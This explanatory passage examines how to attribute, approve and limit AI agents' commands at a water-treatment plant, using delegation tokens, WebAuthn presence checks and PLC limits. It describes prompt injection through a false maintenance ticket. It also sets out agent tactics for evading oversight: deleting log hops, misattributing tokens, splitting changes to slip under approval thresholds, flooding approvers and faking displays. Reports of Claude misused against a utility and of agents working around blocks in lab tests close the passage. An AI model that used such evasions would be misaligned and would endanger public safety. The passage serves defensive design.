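The two missing checks reflect a change of purpose. In March, agents were to verify the token before acting, and tools were to verify it before carrying out a command. The October draft forbids using the token in any access decision. If the maintenance agent presents a broken token or none, the SCADA server must apply its ordinary access rules and leave the token problem to auditors.

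Dalugoda made the change after a reviewer, Alan Karp, objected that the token would become a second access-control system alongside the plant's own. This second system would give attackers another way in, and other software might mistake its refusals for faults. At the works, an agent trying to lower an excessive dose could fail because its token had expired.

The record still gives auditors a way to find out where a task went wrong. Each agent passes on its own reading of the request, so the meaning can shift even if every agent stays within its permissions. Dalugoda compares this to an intern who is asked to fetch a coffee and returns with a bag of coffee beans. An auditor can compare the operator's words with each agent's summary and look for the step where the task changed.

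### Who signs the hops

In the October draft, the issuer still signs every hop with the same key it used for the root signature. The maintenance agent submits its entry, and the issuer signs what it receives. Sig 2 therefore proves that the issuer recorded a hop under the maintenance agent's name, but not that the agent wrote the hop, agreed to it or knew about it. Anyone who controls the issuer's key can invent a whole chain, including the operator's request, and it will pass every check. Showing that a human made the first grant requires separate proof.

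Because of the shared key, an agent also cannot extend the chain unless it can reach the issuer, although an auditor can check the chain offline. If the maintenance agent loses its connection at 02:10, it cannot add a signed hop at 02:14.

In March, Dalugoda planned to give each agent its own signing key in the next version. The October draft makes this an option for a future version and keeps issuer signing as the standard method, on the grounds that developers handle signing badly. OAuth 1.0 required every app to sign its requests, and OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement because developers found it hard to get right. A plant can fill much of the gap now by having the agent sign its request to the SCADA server and storing that request with the HDP token. If the issuer invented a hop, there would be no matching request from the agent.

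A missing hop is harder to notice. Each signature covers only earlier entries, so anyone can delete hop 2 and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. If the maintenance agent then presents the token, the SCADA server can detect that the last recorded hop belongs to a different agent. But the planning agent could delete the hop, present the token itself and match the record. It could also hand over the job without recording a hop. Dalugoda recommends leaving the recording of hops to a component outside the agents' control, such as the gateway through which they reach their tools.

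Capability systems reduce this problem by using the same object to grant authority and to record the grant. The operator signs a certificate that lets the planning agent change the chlorine set-point, and the planning agent signs another that passes the same authority or less to the maintenance agent. The maintenance agent must present both certificates to use the authority, and the SCADA server can keep copies that no agent can remove. Dalugoda calls these certificates the better record of the authority an agent used. The October draft sketches how to store the operator's request and the agents' summaries in the certificates, so that each agent would also sign its own summary.

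### Logs that the agents sign themselves

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) moves the chain from the token to a shared log. Every agent signs its events with its own key, people sign their approvals, and each event points to the one before it. The chlorine change would appear in the log as the operator's request, the planning agent's hand-over and the maintenance agent's command, each with a different signature.

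The log is a Merkle tree. Software hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The log's operator regularly signs the latest root. Changing an old event changes the root, so anybody who kept an earlier signed root can detect the alteration. A server can show that an event is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes.

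Once the maintenance agent's event is in the log, the planning agent cannot quietly remove it, whereas it could remove an HDP hop. An agent can still act without logging anything. The next agent is supposed to refuse work from a caller whose history is missing, but a SCADA server that doesn't check the log will carry out the command anyway. To check it, the server must reach the service that supplies the proofs, which may be impossible on an isolated plant network.

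Malkapuram and colleagues work through one example, in which agents and officials prepare a cloud service for US government security approval, but they report no test. Officials in the example sign off at each major stage, whereas at a treatment works, one request in the evening might be followed by dozens of agent actions before morning.

### Checks before the equipment moves

A record that auditors read afterwards cannot take chlorine back out of the water. Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026) extends HDP to robots and other equipment, and requires a check before each physical action. It sorts actions by how hard they are to undo:

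| Class | Meaning | Example | Required before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor | A standard HDP token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking up and placing an object | A valid token with the physical extension; the system logs the action |
| 2 | Irreversible under normal conditions | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | The same token, plus confirmation from the person who gave authority |
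| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | Surgical incision | Explicit permission in the token and confirmation by two people; otherwise prohibited |

The extended token also identifies the physical machine, the actions it may perform, the areas it must avoid and its limits on force and speed. It contains a hash of the AI model that drives the machine, so a changed model fails the check. A program called a guard intercepts each command, compares it with the token and writes a log entry before allowing any movement.

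Helixar Labs lists water-treatment valves among the possible uses. Since dispensing fluid is Class 2, the maintenance agent would probably have to wait for the operator to confirm the set-point of 1.8. The guard would have to sit in front of the SCADA server, because HDP-P keeps its checks out of the fast loops that drive motors. It would therefore check the set-point only once, and the controller would then keep dosing to that value.

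If the operator doesn't answer, HDP-P calls for a "safe stop". A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a dosing pump that stopped would leave the water without disinfectant, so the waterworks would have to define a safe stop as staying at 1.2.

HDP-P also builds on the first version of HDP and blocks commands whose tokens fail, which the current draft, from October, forbids. The October draft mentions chains of physical commands as a possible separate use of the same signing method, but gives no details. Until Dalugoda reconciles the two, a works could keep an HDP token as its record and give the guard a different credential to check.

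*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a separate proposal for robots, would measure how far permissions have spread beyond the original grant:

```
scope creep = 1 − (current permissions that were in the original grant ÷ all current permissions)
```

If the maintenance agent had five permissions and only four came from the operator's grant, the score would be 0.2. A score near 1 means that little of what the agent may now do was in the grant. The proposal requires fresh human consent for irreversible actions, regardless of the scores. A chlorine change made for a bad reason would score zero, because the operator granted permission to change the chlorine.

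### What the tests cover

The published tests of HDP-P use a simulated robot arm. In the abstract of the HDP-P paper, Dalugoda reports that the guard stopped unauthorised Class 3 actions during prompt-injection attacks and took less than 100 milliseconds. Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo* lets visitors try a similar attack. A Google model, Gemma, plans the arm's movements, and injected text makes it generate a request for 50 newtons of force at 2 metres per second in an area where people work. The token allows 35 newtons and 0.4 metres per second.

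The guard in the demo has six gates. The injected command passes the first, which checks the token's signature, because the hijacked model is working under a genuine token. It fails at the second, which bars Class 3 actions. The token's limits stop the arm, rather than the proof of human delegation, so a command with moderate force in a permitted area would go through no matter who planted it.

The guard also has to check what the machine will actually do. In the sample code for *hdp-physical*, Helixar's software package, the command includes figures for force and speed, and the guard compares them with the limits. This works only if the motor receives the same figures. If the agent can describe one movement to the guard and send another to the arm, it can bypass the check. The chlorine command is easier to check because a guard in front of the SCADA server can read the 1.8 in the request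 and forward that same request.

### A valid chain to an unwanted dose

Suppose an attacker files a false maintenance ticket saying that a laboratory sample showed too little chlorine. The planning agent reads it and asks the maintenance agent to raise the set-point to 1.8. The maintenance agent makes the change and records "raised set-point after low laboratory result". The operator authorised both agents to manage the chlorine, both had permission to act, and every signature is valid. The attacker does not appear in the chain, because planting text in an agent's inputs is not a delegation.

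Dalugoda accepted this limit in the March paper, writing that HDP cannot detect a genuine hop whose summary misrepresents the action's purpose. He was more hopeful about invented hops, since forging one requires the issuer's key. But a hijacked agent can submit a false summary and the issuer will sign it, so the agent doesn't need to forge anything.

Having the gateway write the hops would partly help. The gateway can detect that the set-point went from 1.2 to 1.8, so the agent could not record a smaller change. But the gateway cannot check whether the laboratory result was real. An auditor who compares the summary with the operator's request would find nothing odd either, because the operator wanted the agents to raise a low chlorine level.

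A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Delegation records help with one version of this problem. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, an agent deleted firewall logs at an insider's request. If the agent had needed a token with the insider as its subject, the firewall could have checked the insider's rights and refused. This works only when the person making the request is in the delegation chain, so it would not stop the author of the false ticket, who is outside it.

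An agent that serves several people may also record an action under the wrong person's token. The maintenance agent might hold one token from the operator and another from a contractor, both covering the chlorine set-point. If it raises the dose for the contractor but records the change under the operator's token, the record will pass every check and implicate the operator. In the October draft, Dalugoda requires agents to use the token for the task that prompted the action, but concedes that HDP cannot detect a violation. The works could reduce the risk by running a separate copy of the agent for each person, with access only to that person's tokens.

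Supporters can reply that the chain, unlike a record naming only the maintenance agent, would still lead investigators to the planning agent, which read the ticket. To prevent the change, though, the operator would have needed to grant narrower permission, such as to move the set-point only between 1.0 and 1.5. The SCADA server could then have refused 1.8 without any information about the ticket.

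Many commands in a plant also have no recent request behind them. The maintenance agent might check the chlorine every night because an engineer set up the job in March. A chain that starts with the engineer would be accurate, but the engineer knew nothing about conditions on the night of the change and may have left since. The works could instead have the operator renew the grant at the start of each shift, which would put somebody on duty at the head of the chain. But an operator who renews the same grant every evening may give it little thought.

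## The view that a person should prove presence for dangerous commands

Agent keys and delegation records work only if agents cooperate, and an agent can avoid both by using the operator's token. Supporters of presence checks would require proof from people instead. The SCADA server would refuse any command on a short list of dangerous ones unless it came with fresh evidence that a person was present. The agent might still hold the operator's token, but it could not touch a device in the operator's hand.

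One argument for this view is that a waterworks cannot expect to identify every agent, since anyone can start another and some will be hostile or hijacked, but it might employ only a dozen operators and can hand each of them a device in person. Dangerous commands are also rare. An agent may make small changes to the chlorine dose many times a night, but staff rarely raise it by half, switch off the high-chlorine alarm or load new logic into the PLC.

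The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, argues that the internet's trust systems were built on the assumption that a human is at the keyboard, and that agents break this assumption. A presence check would restore it for the most important commands.

### Signing the change from 1.2 to 1.8

The usual tool is WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, which many websites accept in place of passwords. W3C published the latest version, *Web Authentication* (2026), as a formal recommendation in August. The person uses an authenticator, which may be a phone, a USB security key or part of a laptop. At registration, the authenticator creates a key pair for one service, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service.

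Each later signature covers two flags. User presence means that someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, password or biometric. The works would want both for a chlorine change, because anyone walking past the desk could touch the authenticator.

In an ordinary login, the server sends a random challenge and the authenticator signs it. The challenge can also carry a hash of an exact command, a method that Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, build into an approval gateway for agents. A simplified version for the works would be:

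```
command     = set chlorine set-point from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L,
              expires 02:19:07
challenge   = 32 random bytes + SHA-256(command)
client data = type of request, challenge, web address
signature   = sign(authenticator data + SHA-256(client data))
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean that one value follows another. The exchange would run like this:

1. At 02:14 the maintenance agent asks for 1.8. The SCADA server finds the change on its list of dangerous commands and stores it without carrying it out. It writes the command in a fixed format, so that 1.8 and 1.80 cannot produce different hashes.
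2. The server adds 32 random bytes to the hash and sends the result to the operator's device as the challenge.
3. The browser or app on that device combines the challenge with the web address that sent it, and passes a hash of both to the authenticator.
4. The authenticator asks for a fingerprint or PIN, then signs that hash along with its own data. Those data include a hash of the server's domain name, a usage counter and one byte of flags. If presence and verification are the only flags set, the byte reads 00000101.
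5. The server checks the signature, the address, both flags and the challenge. It also checks the counter, because a number that fails to rise may mean that someone has cloned the authenticator.
6. If the set-point is still 1.2, the server carries out the command it stored in step 1.

The same command always has the same hash, so without the random bytes (a nonce), someone could reuse tonight's approval. W3C requires random challenges for this reason and recommends at least 16 bytes. Including the old value of 1.2 prevents the server from applying an approved modest rise after conditions have changed.

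An investigator with the operator's public key can later verify that the operator's authenticator signed this exact change. The reliability of the flags depends on the authenticator. W3C defines software-only "virtual" authenticators for testing websites, with settings that make every presence and verification check succeed. A works that accepted any key at registration might enrol one of these. It can reduce the risk by enrolling staff in person and requiring a manufacturer's attestation that identifies the authenticator's model.

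Many passkeys also sync between a person's devices, so the private key does not stay on the device that made it. The signed data include flags that show whether a key can sync, and the works could refuse keys that can.

### The screen matters as much as the key

A typical security key has a button but no screen. It signs a hash of the command but can't show the command itself, so the operator has to read it on the workstation. An agent that controls the workstation could display a value of 1.3 while the key signs a command for 1.8. A fingerprint check would not prevent this substitution, as Ellison and Schneier warned about malicious code.

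Payment regulators have already dealt with this problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules tie the approval code for a remote payment to its amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Similarly, the operator at the works would need to see which set-point was changing and its new value.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, prove that approval cannot be secure if everything between the person and the server passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can read whatever the person is shown and send whatever the person would have sent, so the server cannot distinguish them. The works needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, and that device must meet two conditions:

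- Between the person and the device, either the device can show something the agent cannot read, such as a one-time code, or the person can enter something the agent cannot fake.
- Between the device and the server, either the server can send the device a secret, or the device can send messages that the server can recognise as genuine.

A device is sufficient if and only if it meets both conditions. A button conveys only "yes", so a device with a button meets the first condition only if it also has a screen on which the agent cannot display a false request.

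Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a person who wants the agent to do the approving. An operator who is tired of prompts might try to give the agent the key. The strongest devices prevent this by keeping the key where even their owner cannot extract it, and by proving to the server that they do so. The researchers built a prototype, Countersign, which runs on phones and on Ledger devices, small gadgets made to hold cryptocurrency keys. They compared it with existing products, some of which appear here:

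| Device | Screen the agent cannot fake | Input the agent cannot operate | What an approval shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger device running Countersign | Yes | Yes | A person approved this command, even if the owner wanted an agent to do it |
| Phone running Countersign | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes, the biometric sensor | A person approved this command, if the operating system is intact |
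| Bank-card reader with its own screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | A person approved this command, if the owner is honest |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Someone touched the key |
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No | Someone or something read the message |

Phones are convenient, but on Android they need an internet connection because Countersign obtains fresh evidence from Google, with every approval, that the phone's software is unmodified. A Ledger device suits an isolated plant better because it relies on its manufacturer's certificate only at enrolment. Android once had a feature called Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware drew the prompt and signed what it had displayed. It would have removed the need to trust the rest of the phone, but Google dropped it because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain.

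A second device may not always be worth adding. In experiments, Kodathala and colleagues found that it added nothing measurable to a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. This is consistent with the proof, because Breckenridge and colleagues assume the agent has taken over that machine, and the prompt no longer protects the operator once that happens. At the works, the agent runs on a separate server from the HMI, so a prompt on the HMI might be enough unless the works let the agent operate the HMI's screen.

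Kodathala and colleagues gave the same requests to 15 language models acting as approvers, first with the agent's own description and then with text that trusted software had generated from the stored command. The models caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the software's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No human approvers took part, so the experiment does not show how well a tired operator would do in the middle of the night.

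### Reaching an operator who is elsewhere

The operator may be on call at home when the agent asks for 1.8. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard way to start a request on one system and approve it on another device. The standard, known as CIBA, came from the telecoms and identity industries. Its examples include a call centre confirming who is calling and a shopper approving a payment on a phone.

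At the works, the SCADA server would send a login provider a request identifying the operator. The provider would reply at once with a reference number, then contact the operator's phone. The server could check repeatedly for the result ("poll" mode), wait for a notice that it was ready ("ping") or have the provider deliver it directly ("push"). If the operator approved, the server would receive a token. If the operator refused, it would receive an error, and if the request expired, it might receive a different one. In either case, the set-point would stay at 1.2.

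CIBA has an optional "binding message", a short text that appears on both devices so that the person can match them. The message can be just a random code, but the works could use it to show the requested change, such as "Chlorine 1.2 to 1.8". A February 2026 profile from ConnectID, an Australian digital identity service, makes the message mandatory and requires it to include a readable statement of purpose.

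The system that makes the request also writes the message, so the SCADA server should make the request. Otherwise the agent would be describing its own command. The token is also weaker evidence than a signature over the command, because an investigator has to trust the provider's account of what the operator approved. The works could use CIBA to reach the operator and WebAuthn to sign the change.

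Someone who has just woken up will need more than two numbers. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that an agent's request for extra permission should make sense out of context. For the chlorine change, the request might name the site and give the latest readings and the agent's reason, with the reason labeled as the agent's own.

### What is available in 2026

Many agents already stop for approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on it in some form. But they examined ten software frameworks that run agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. Most of the stronger designs are still prototypes or proposals.

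*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines human approval with agent keys. The agent has its own hardware-held key, and a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate listing what the agent may do. Each of the agent's signatures carries two flags. One means the action falls within the mandate, and the other means a human approved this exact action. When the second flag is set, the approver's own WebAuthn signature over a hash of the action must be attached. Someone reading the works' log could then tell a routine adjustment from the jump to 1.8 and see who approved the jump. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

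In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents, and work on payments by agents that draws on contributions from Google and Mastercard. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists setting clear boundaries between actions that users start and actions that agents start among the group's tasks. The works needs that distinction, but the alliance is designing for online accounts and shopping, so somebody would have to adapt the results to industrial equipment.

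The company World issues digital credentials to people after checking that they have not already received one. It also offers a package that blocks an agent's action until a person provides proof from such a credential. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the package does not meet their conditions, because the person sees a description that the agent wrote and nothing ties that description to the proof. The server can confirm that a verified human responded, but not what that human agreed to.

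### Personhood credentials

World's product is a kind of personhood credential. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose these credentials in *Personhood credentials* as a way for people to show online services that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer such as a government first checks the person offline, perhaps through a visit or a physical document. The person's device then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

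The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that each service see the person under a different pseudonym, so that services cannot link their records of that person even if they cooperate with the issuer. A service can still recognise a returning user, so it can limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned. Adler and colleagues say AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break the strongest cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits.

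A waterworks already knows its operators, so it would gain little from these credentials, but they might help a utility that deals with strangers. For example, if a grid operator let households offer their home batteries as backup power, an attacker with thousands of fake accounts could switch many batteries at once. Limiting each credential to one account would make those fake accounts much harder to create.

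A personhood credential shows that a human obtained it, but it does not by itself link a person to a command, because the account holder may since have handed the account to an agent. To show that a person approved the change to 1.8, the works would still need a presence check tied to the command.

Much of the debate concerns privacy and power. Adler and colleagues fear that, without such credentials, institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts will demand legal identification and gain a record of everything a person does online. But they also warn that people who can't get a credential may lose access to services, and that people who doubt the privacy protections may speak less freely. They add that issuers and large services could gain too much control, and that thieves could steal credentials.

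Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, which would give people a choice and avoid a single powerful gatekeeper. This would loosen the limit on credentials per person, since someone who qualifies with three issuers can hold three credentials. World enforces a stricter limit but needs one global registry to do it.

Anonymity is also less appropriate in a control room than in an online forum. If an overdose reaches the public, investigators will want to know who approved it, and a well-designed personhood credential would not reveal that person's name.

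### Key switches, two-person rules and seals

Industry had presence checks long before passkeys. Many PLCs have a key switch on the front. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controller typically rejects new control logic, so an engineer has to walk to the cabinet and turn the key to change it. The switch usually doesn't block a new set-point, because the controller treats that as data, not part of its program.

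A key switch protects the controller only if staff turn it back from the "program" position. In 2017, attackers loaded malicious code onto safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where the switch had been left in that position. A server that accepted one touch as permission for a whole shift would have the same weakness, which is a reason to tie each approval to a single command. Industrial robots use a stricter check. A technician working close to a robot in manual mode has to keep holding a switch, and the arm stops when they let go. Chlorine dosing can't work that way, because the pump will follow the new set-point for hours after the operator has left.

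Two-person rules protect against a single rogue or mistaken employee. In US missile control centres, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The works could do something similar by requiring two operators to sign the same command hash with different authenticators. It should also require user verification, since otherwise one operator could borrow another's security key and touch both. Small works may have only one person on the night shift, so the second approval would often come by phone from somebody who cannot see the plant.

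Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, while a company or other legal person creates an electronic seal. A qualified signature, the highest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The law presumes that data with a qualified seal came from the organisation and have not been altered. The works could follow the same pattern by putting its seal on its agents' routine commands and requiring an operator's signature on dangerous ones.

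An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it cannot be a signatory under eIDAS, though it could trigger a seal on the company's behalf. For the two higher grades of signature, the regulation also expects the signatory to have sole control of the signing key, with a high level of confidence. An operator who let an agent use the key freely would undermine that control. eIDAS was written mainly for documents and online transactions and does not require plants to sign their commands.

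### When nobody can answer

The most serious objection is that requiring proof of presence can delay an urgent command. If contaminated water reaches the works at 02:14, more chlorine may be needed immediately, but the operator's phone may be charging in another room. An attacker could also cause the delay. The proof by Breckenridge and colleagues assumes that an attacker can block or delay any message, so it can show that the server will not accept a false approval, but not that a real one will arrive.

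Supporters can reply that the works should keep a manual control at the equipment, which needs no network and already requires someone to be there. It could also provide an emergency override that takes effect immediately, sets off an alarm and leaves a record for review the next morning. An intruder could abuse the override too, but would set off the alarm. The works must also decide in advance what happens when a request expires, because staying at 1.2 is sensible on most nights but dangerous on a few.

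SpruceID argues that requiring a new authorization from a person for every agent interaction creates unnecessary overhead. It would give agents their own identities and limited permissions, and send only requests for extra permission to a human or to another agent that a human has authorized to approve them. Most supporters of presence checks could accept letting agents act within limited permissions, since they want to reserve the checks for dangerous commands. They could not accept an agent as the approver, because its approval would not show that a person was present.

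Reserving the checks for large changes lets an agent avoid them by making several small ones. If the works requires approval only for changes of more than 0.2 mg/L, an agent can go from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L in six steps of 0.1. To catch this, the server would have to add up the changes over several hours. A hostile agent might also send so many requests that the operator approves one just to stop them. Kodathala and colleagues limit how many requests an agent can make and lock it out after repeated refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of their trials with a simulated human approver.

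### Exclusion, monitoring and borrowed devices

Presence checks can exclude staff as well as agents. Fingerprint readers work poorly with gloves or worn skin, and some employees don't own a suitable phone or don't want their employer's software on it. WebAuthn allows a PIN in place of a biometric and lets one person register several authenticators, so the works could issue its own devices and keep spares. Countersign's phone version is less flexible because it requires a biometric for every approval.

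The biometric poses little privacy risk to staff because the authenticator checks it internally and sends the server only a flag. The approval log is more sensitive because it records when and how quickly each operator responded, which a manager could use to monitor breaks or rank employees. The works can restrict who reads the log and delete old entries, but it cannot remove the names without losing the evidence it wanted.

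Staff can also lend their devices. W3C notes that several people may enrol fingerprints on one authenticator or know the same PIN, so user verification does not identify to the server which of them was there. An operator who wants to sleep during the night shift could leave a phone and PIN with a colleague. Breckenridge and colleagues say that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent one person from handing the device to another. The works would also have to make sure that nobody else's biometric was enrolled.

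Lending a device to an agent is harder because something has to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents cannot press it, though they accept that a determined person could rig up a motor to do so. An owner who did that could hardly claim later that the agent had acted without their knowledge. In a plant where agents control robot arms, the assumption also depends on staff keeping their devices out of the arms' reach.

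## The view that limits on the command matter more than its author

A chlorine dose of 18 mg/L could make people ill even if a presence check proves that an operator approved it. Engineers who favour limits therefore want the plant to reject a dangerous value no matter who sends it. Because this check needs no information about the sender, it covers an operator's typing mistake, a hijacked agent and a software fault, and it works in controllers whose protocol has no field for the sender's identity.

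### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, promotes a form of this view called cyber-informed engineering. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, ask engineers to work out what a skilled attacker could make the physical process do, then change the design to prevent or limit it. They treat a false set-point as a new type of disturbance. Engineers already design control loops to cope with disturbances, such as a sudden change in the incoming water, whatever the cause.

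Lampe and Gold look for danger in the combination of three things: the quantity that could become harmful, the equipment that can change it, and the barriers that contain the result. At the water works, these are the chlorine concentration, the dosing pump, and the tank and outlet valve between the pump and the town.

The pump's size alone limits the dose. Leaving aside the chlorine that reacts with impurities:

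```
dose (mg/L) = chlorine fed (grams per hour) ÷ water flow (cubic metres per hour)
```

If 500 cubic metres of water flow through a treatment plant each hour, a dose of 1.2 mg/L requires 600 grams of chlorine an hour. A pump that can feed at most 1,000 grams an hour cannot exceed 2.0 mg/L at that flow, whatever command it receives. At night, when the flow might fall to 200 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could reach 5.0 mg/L. US rules set a limit of 4 mg/L, averaged over a year, so the plant needs other protection at night. A small pump also leaves less spare capacity for an emergency.

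Idaho National Laboratory prefers to eliminate a hazard, substitute something safer or build in an engineered control. It considers policies and procedures cheap but less effective. By that ranking, instructing an agent to stay below 2.0 mg/L is a procedure and therefore one of the less effective controls.

### Limits inside the controller

The simplest software limit is a clamp. The PLC compares each new set-point with a minimum and a maximum in its own program, say 0.8 and 2.0 mg/L. Some clamps replace an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one, but then a mistaken entry of 18 mg/L would still raise the dose to 2.0. Refusing the value and sounding an alarm is safer here.

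A rate limit controls how fast the dose can change. The PLC stores the requested set-point separately from the working set-point that it uses to run the pump. In each cycle, it moves the working value towards the requested one by no more than 0.2 mg/L per hour. The change from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L would take three hours, which gives staff time to notice. An agent might split the change into six small requests to avoid an approval rule, but this would not make the dose change any faster.

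If only the agent's own tool enforces these limits, an intruder who connects directly to the PLC can bypass them. If the limits are in the PLC's program, someone who can rewrite that program can remove them. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts that could read and write such programs.

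### Safety systems outside the controller

An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process. The works could install a second chlorine analyser after the dosing point and connect it to a separate safety controller. At 3.5 mg/L, this controller would cut the pump's power and close the outlet valve, so that neither over-chlorinated nor untreated water reached the town. The controller would accept no set-points from the SCADA server, so nobody could raise the 3.5 mg/L limit from there.

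The second analyser also protects against false readings. If an attacker makes the main sensor read low, the PLC adds chlorine, and the clamp does not prevent this because the set-point is still 1.2.

A hardwired interlock is simpler still, because it is an electrical circuit with no program. A flow switch wired into the pump's power supply closes the circuit only while water is moving through the main. No network message can run the pump when the water has stopped. Bypassing the switch takes a person with tools at the panel.

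Programmable safety controllers are more vulnerable, as the 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia showed. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say that the Siemens controllers under attack include safety models, and that the attacks could result in tampering with interlocks and emergency shutdowns.

Safety systems can also cause trouble by acting when they should not. If a faulty analyser closes the outlet valve, the town will eventually run out of water. Engineers often install three sensors and set the system to act only when two agree, but that adds cost and maintenance.

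### One-way links

Another way to limit an outside agent is to let it read the plant's data over a link that can't carry anything back. Such a one-way link, or data diode, can use an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. Many network protocols require a reply to each message, so software at each end has to simulate the missing replies. In their OT guidance, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach business networks, so that an AI system does not become a permanent route into the plant.

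An agent beyond the link can only advise the operator, who might still accept bad advice. The link does not restrict an agent already inside the plant, and it fails if the plant has another connection. During the 2026 attacks on water utilities, CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors might have installed cellular modems that the utilities had not documented.

### Permission for one bounded action

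A capability token puts the limits in the permission itself. Whoever holds the token may carry out the action it describes, so the SCADA server checks the token's terms and does not look up the sender's account. One design, which Google researchers published in 2014 under the name macaroons, builds the token from a chain of message authentication codes (MACs):

```
tag 1 = MAC(server's secret, "token 4471: change chlorine set-point once")
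tag 2 = MAC(tag 1, "between 1.2 and 1.5 mg/L")
tag 3 = MAC(tag 2, "before 03:00")
```

The works gives the planning agent the first two terms and tag 2. The planning agent adds the 03:00 deadline, calculates tag 3 and passes the three terms and tag 3 to the maintenance agent. The maintenance agent could add another restriction but cannot remove the deadline, because it does not have tag 2. The SCADA server has the secret, so it can recalculate the chain. It can also check the requested value and the time, and confirm that nobody has used token 4471.

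If a false maintenance ticket leads the agent to request 1.8, the server rejects the request. A thief who steals the token can make one change of up to 1.5 before 3 a.m., and the token does not show who used it.

### What gets past the limits

Suppose the works has the clamp, the rate limit and the safety system, but leaves out capability tokens. This is how the equipment would respond to different commands and attacks at night:

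| Command or attack | Response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Set-point of 18 | The PLC refuses it | None from this command |
| Set-point of 1.8 after a false ticket | The PLC accepts it and takes three hours to reach it | Unneeded chlorine, within the permitted range |
| Set-point of 0.8 as contaminated water arrives | The PLC accepts it and takes two hours to reach it | Germs may survive treatment |
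| New PLC program that runs the pump at full speed | The safety system stops the pump at 3.5 mg/L | Loss of supply if the valve stays closed |
| False low reading from the main sensor | The safety system acts only if chlorine reaches 3.5 mg/L | A long, smaller overdose |
| New password and network address for the PLC | No dosing limit applies | Staff lose control of the equipment |

The 0.8 set-point is the clearest example of a permitted change made at the wrong time. It might be reasonable when the incoming water is clean, so the works cannot simply forbid it. Cybersecurity Magazine describes a hypothetical AI attacker that adjusts chlorine within the permitted thresholds and so may not set off an alarm.

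Engineers can make limits depend on conditions. The PLC could block a command to lower the chlorine while another sensor detects unusually cloudy water. It could also reject an increase requested because of a low laboratory result if two analysers read normally. These rules catch the dangers their designers foresaw, but they sometimes block a correct command, for example when the laboratory is right and the analysers are wrong. CISA and its partners expect operators to move beyond fixed thresholds towards detecting more complex anomalies as their processes mature. An anomaly detector can catch more than a fixed limit, but it lacks some of the certainty that makes fixed limits attractive.

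### AI in attacks on control systems

In the best-documented real case, the attempt failed before any command reached a controller. According to *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's model Claude in January 2026 to explore the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Without any specific briefing on industrial systems, Claude identified one server as a gateway towards the plant and ran an automated password attack against it. An ordinary access check stopped the attack, and Dragos saw no further evidence of a breach of the plant's systems. The case therefore doesn't show how well limits on equipment would have worked.

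Dragos also said that its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. Laboratory tests show what agents can do once somebody directs them at a plant. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They adapted when something blocked them, and in one case got from the network's outer edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

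A much older AI model showed similar persistence in the summer of 2025, when researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude emulate attacks on a model water-treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when a tool the researchers had supplied for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method. Both tests support the engineers' preference for physical limits, because an agent can try another way past a software check but cannot make a pump feed more than its mechanism allows.

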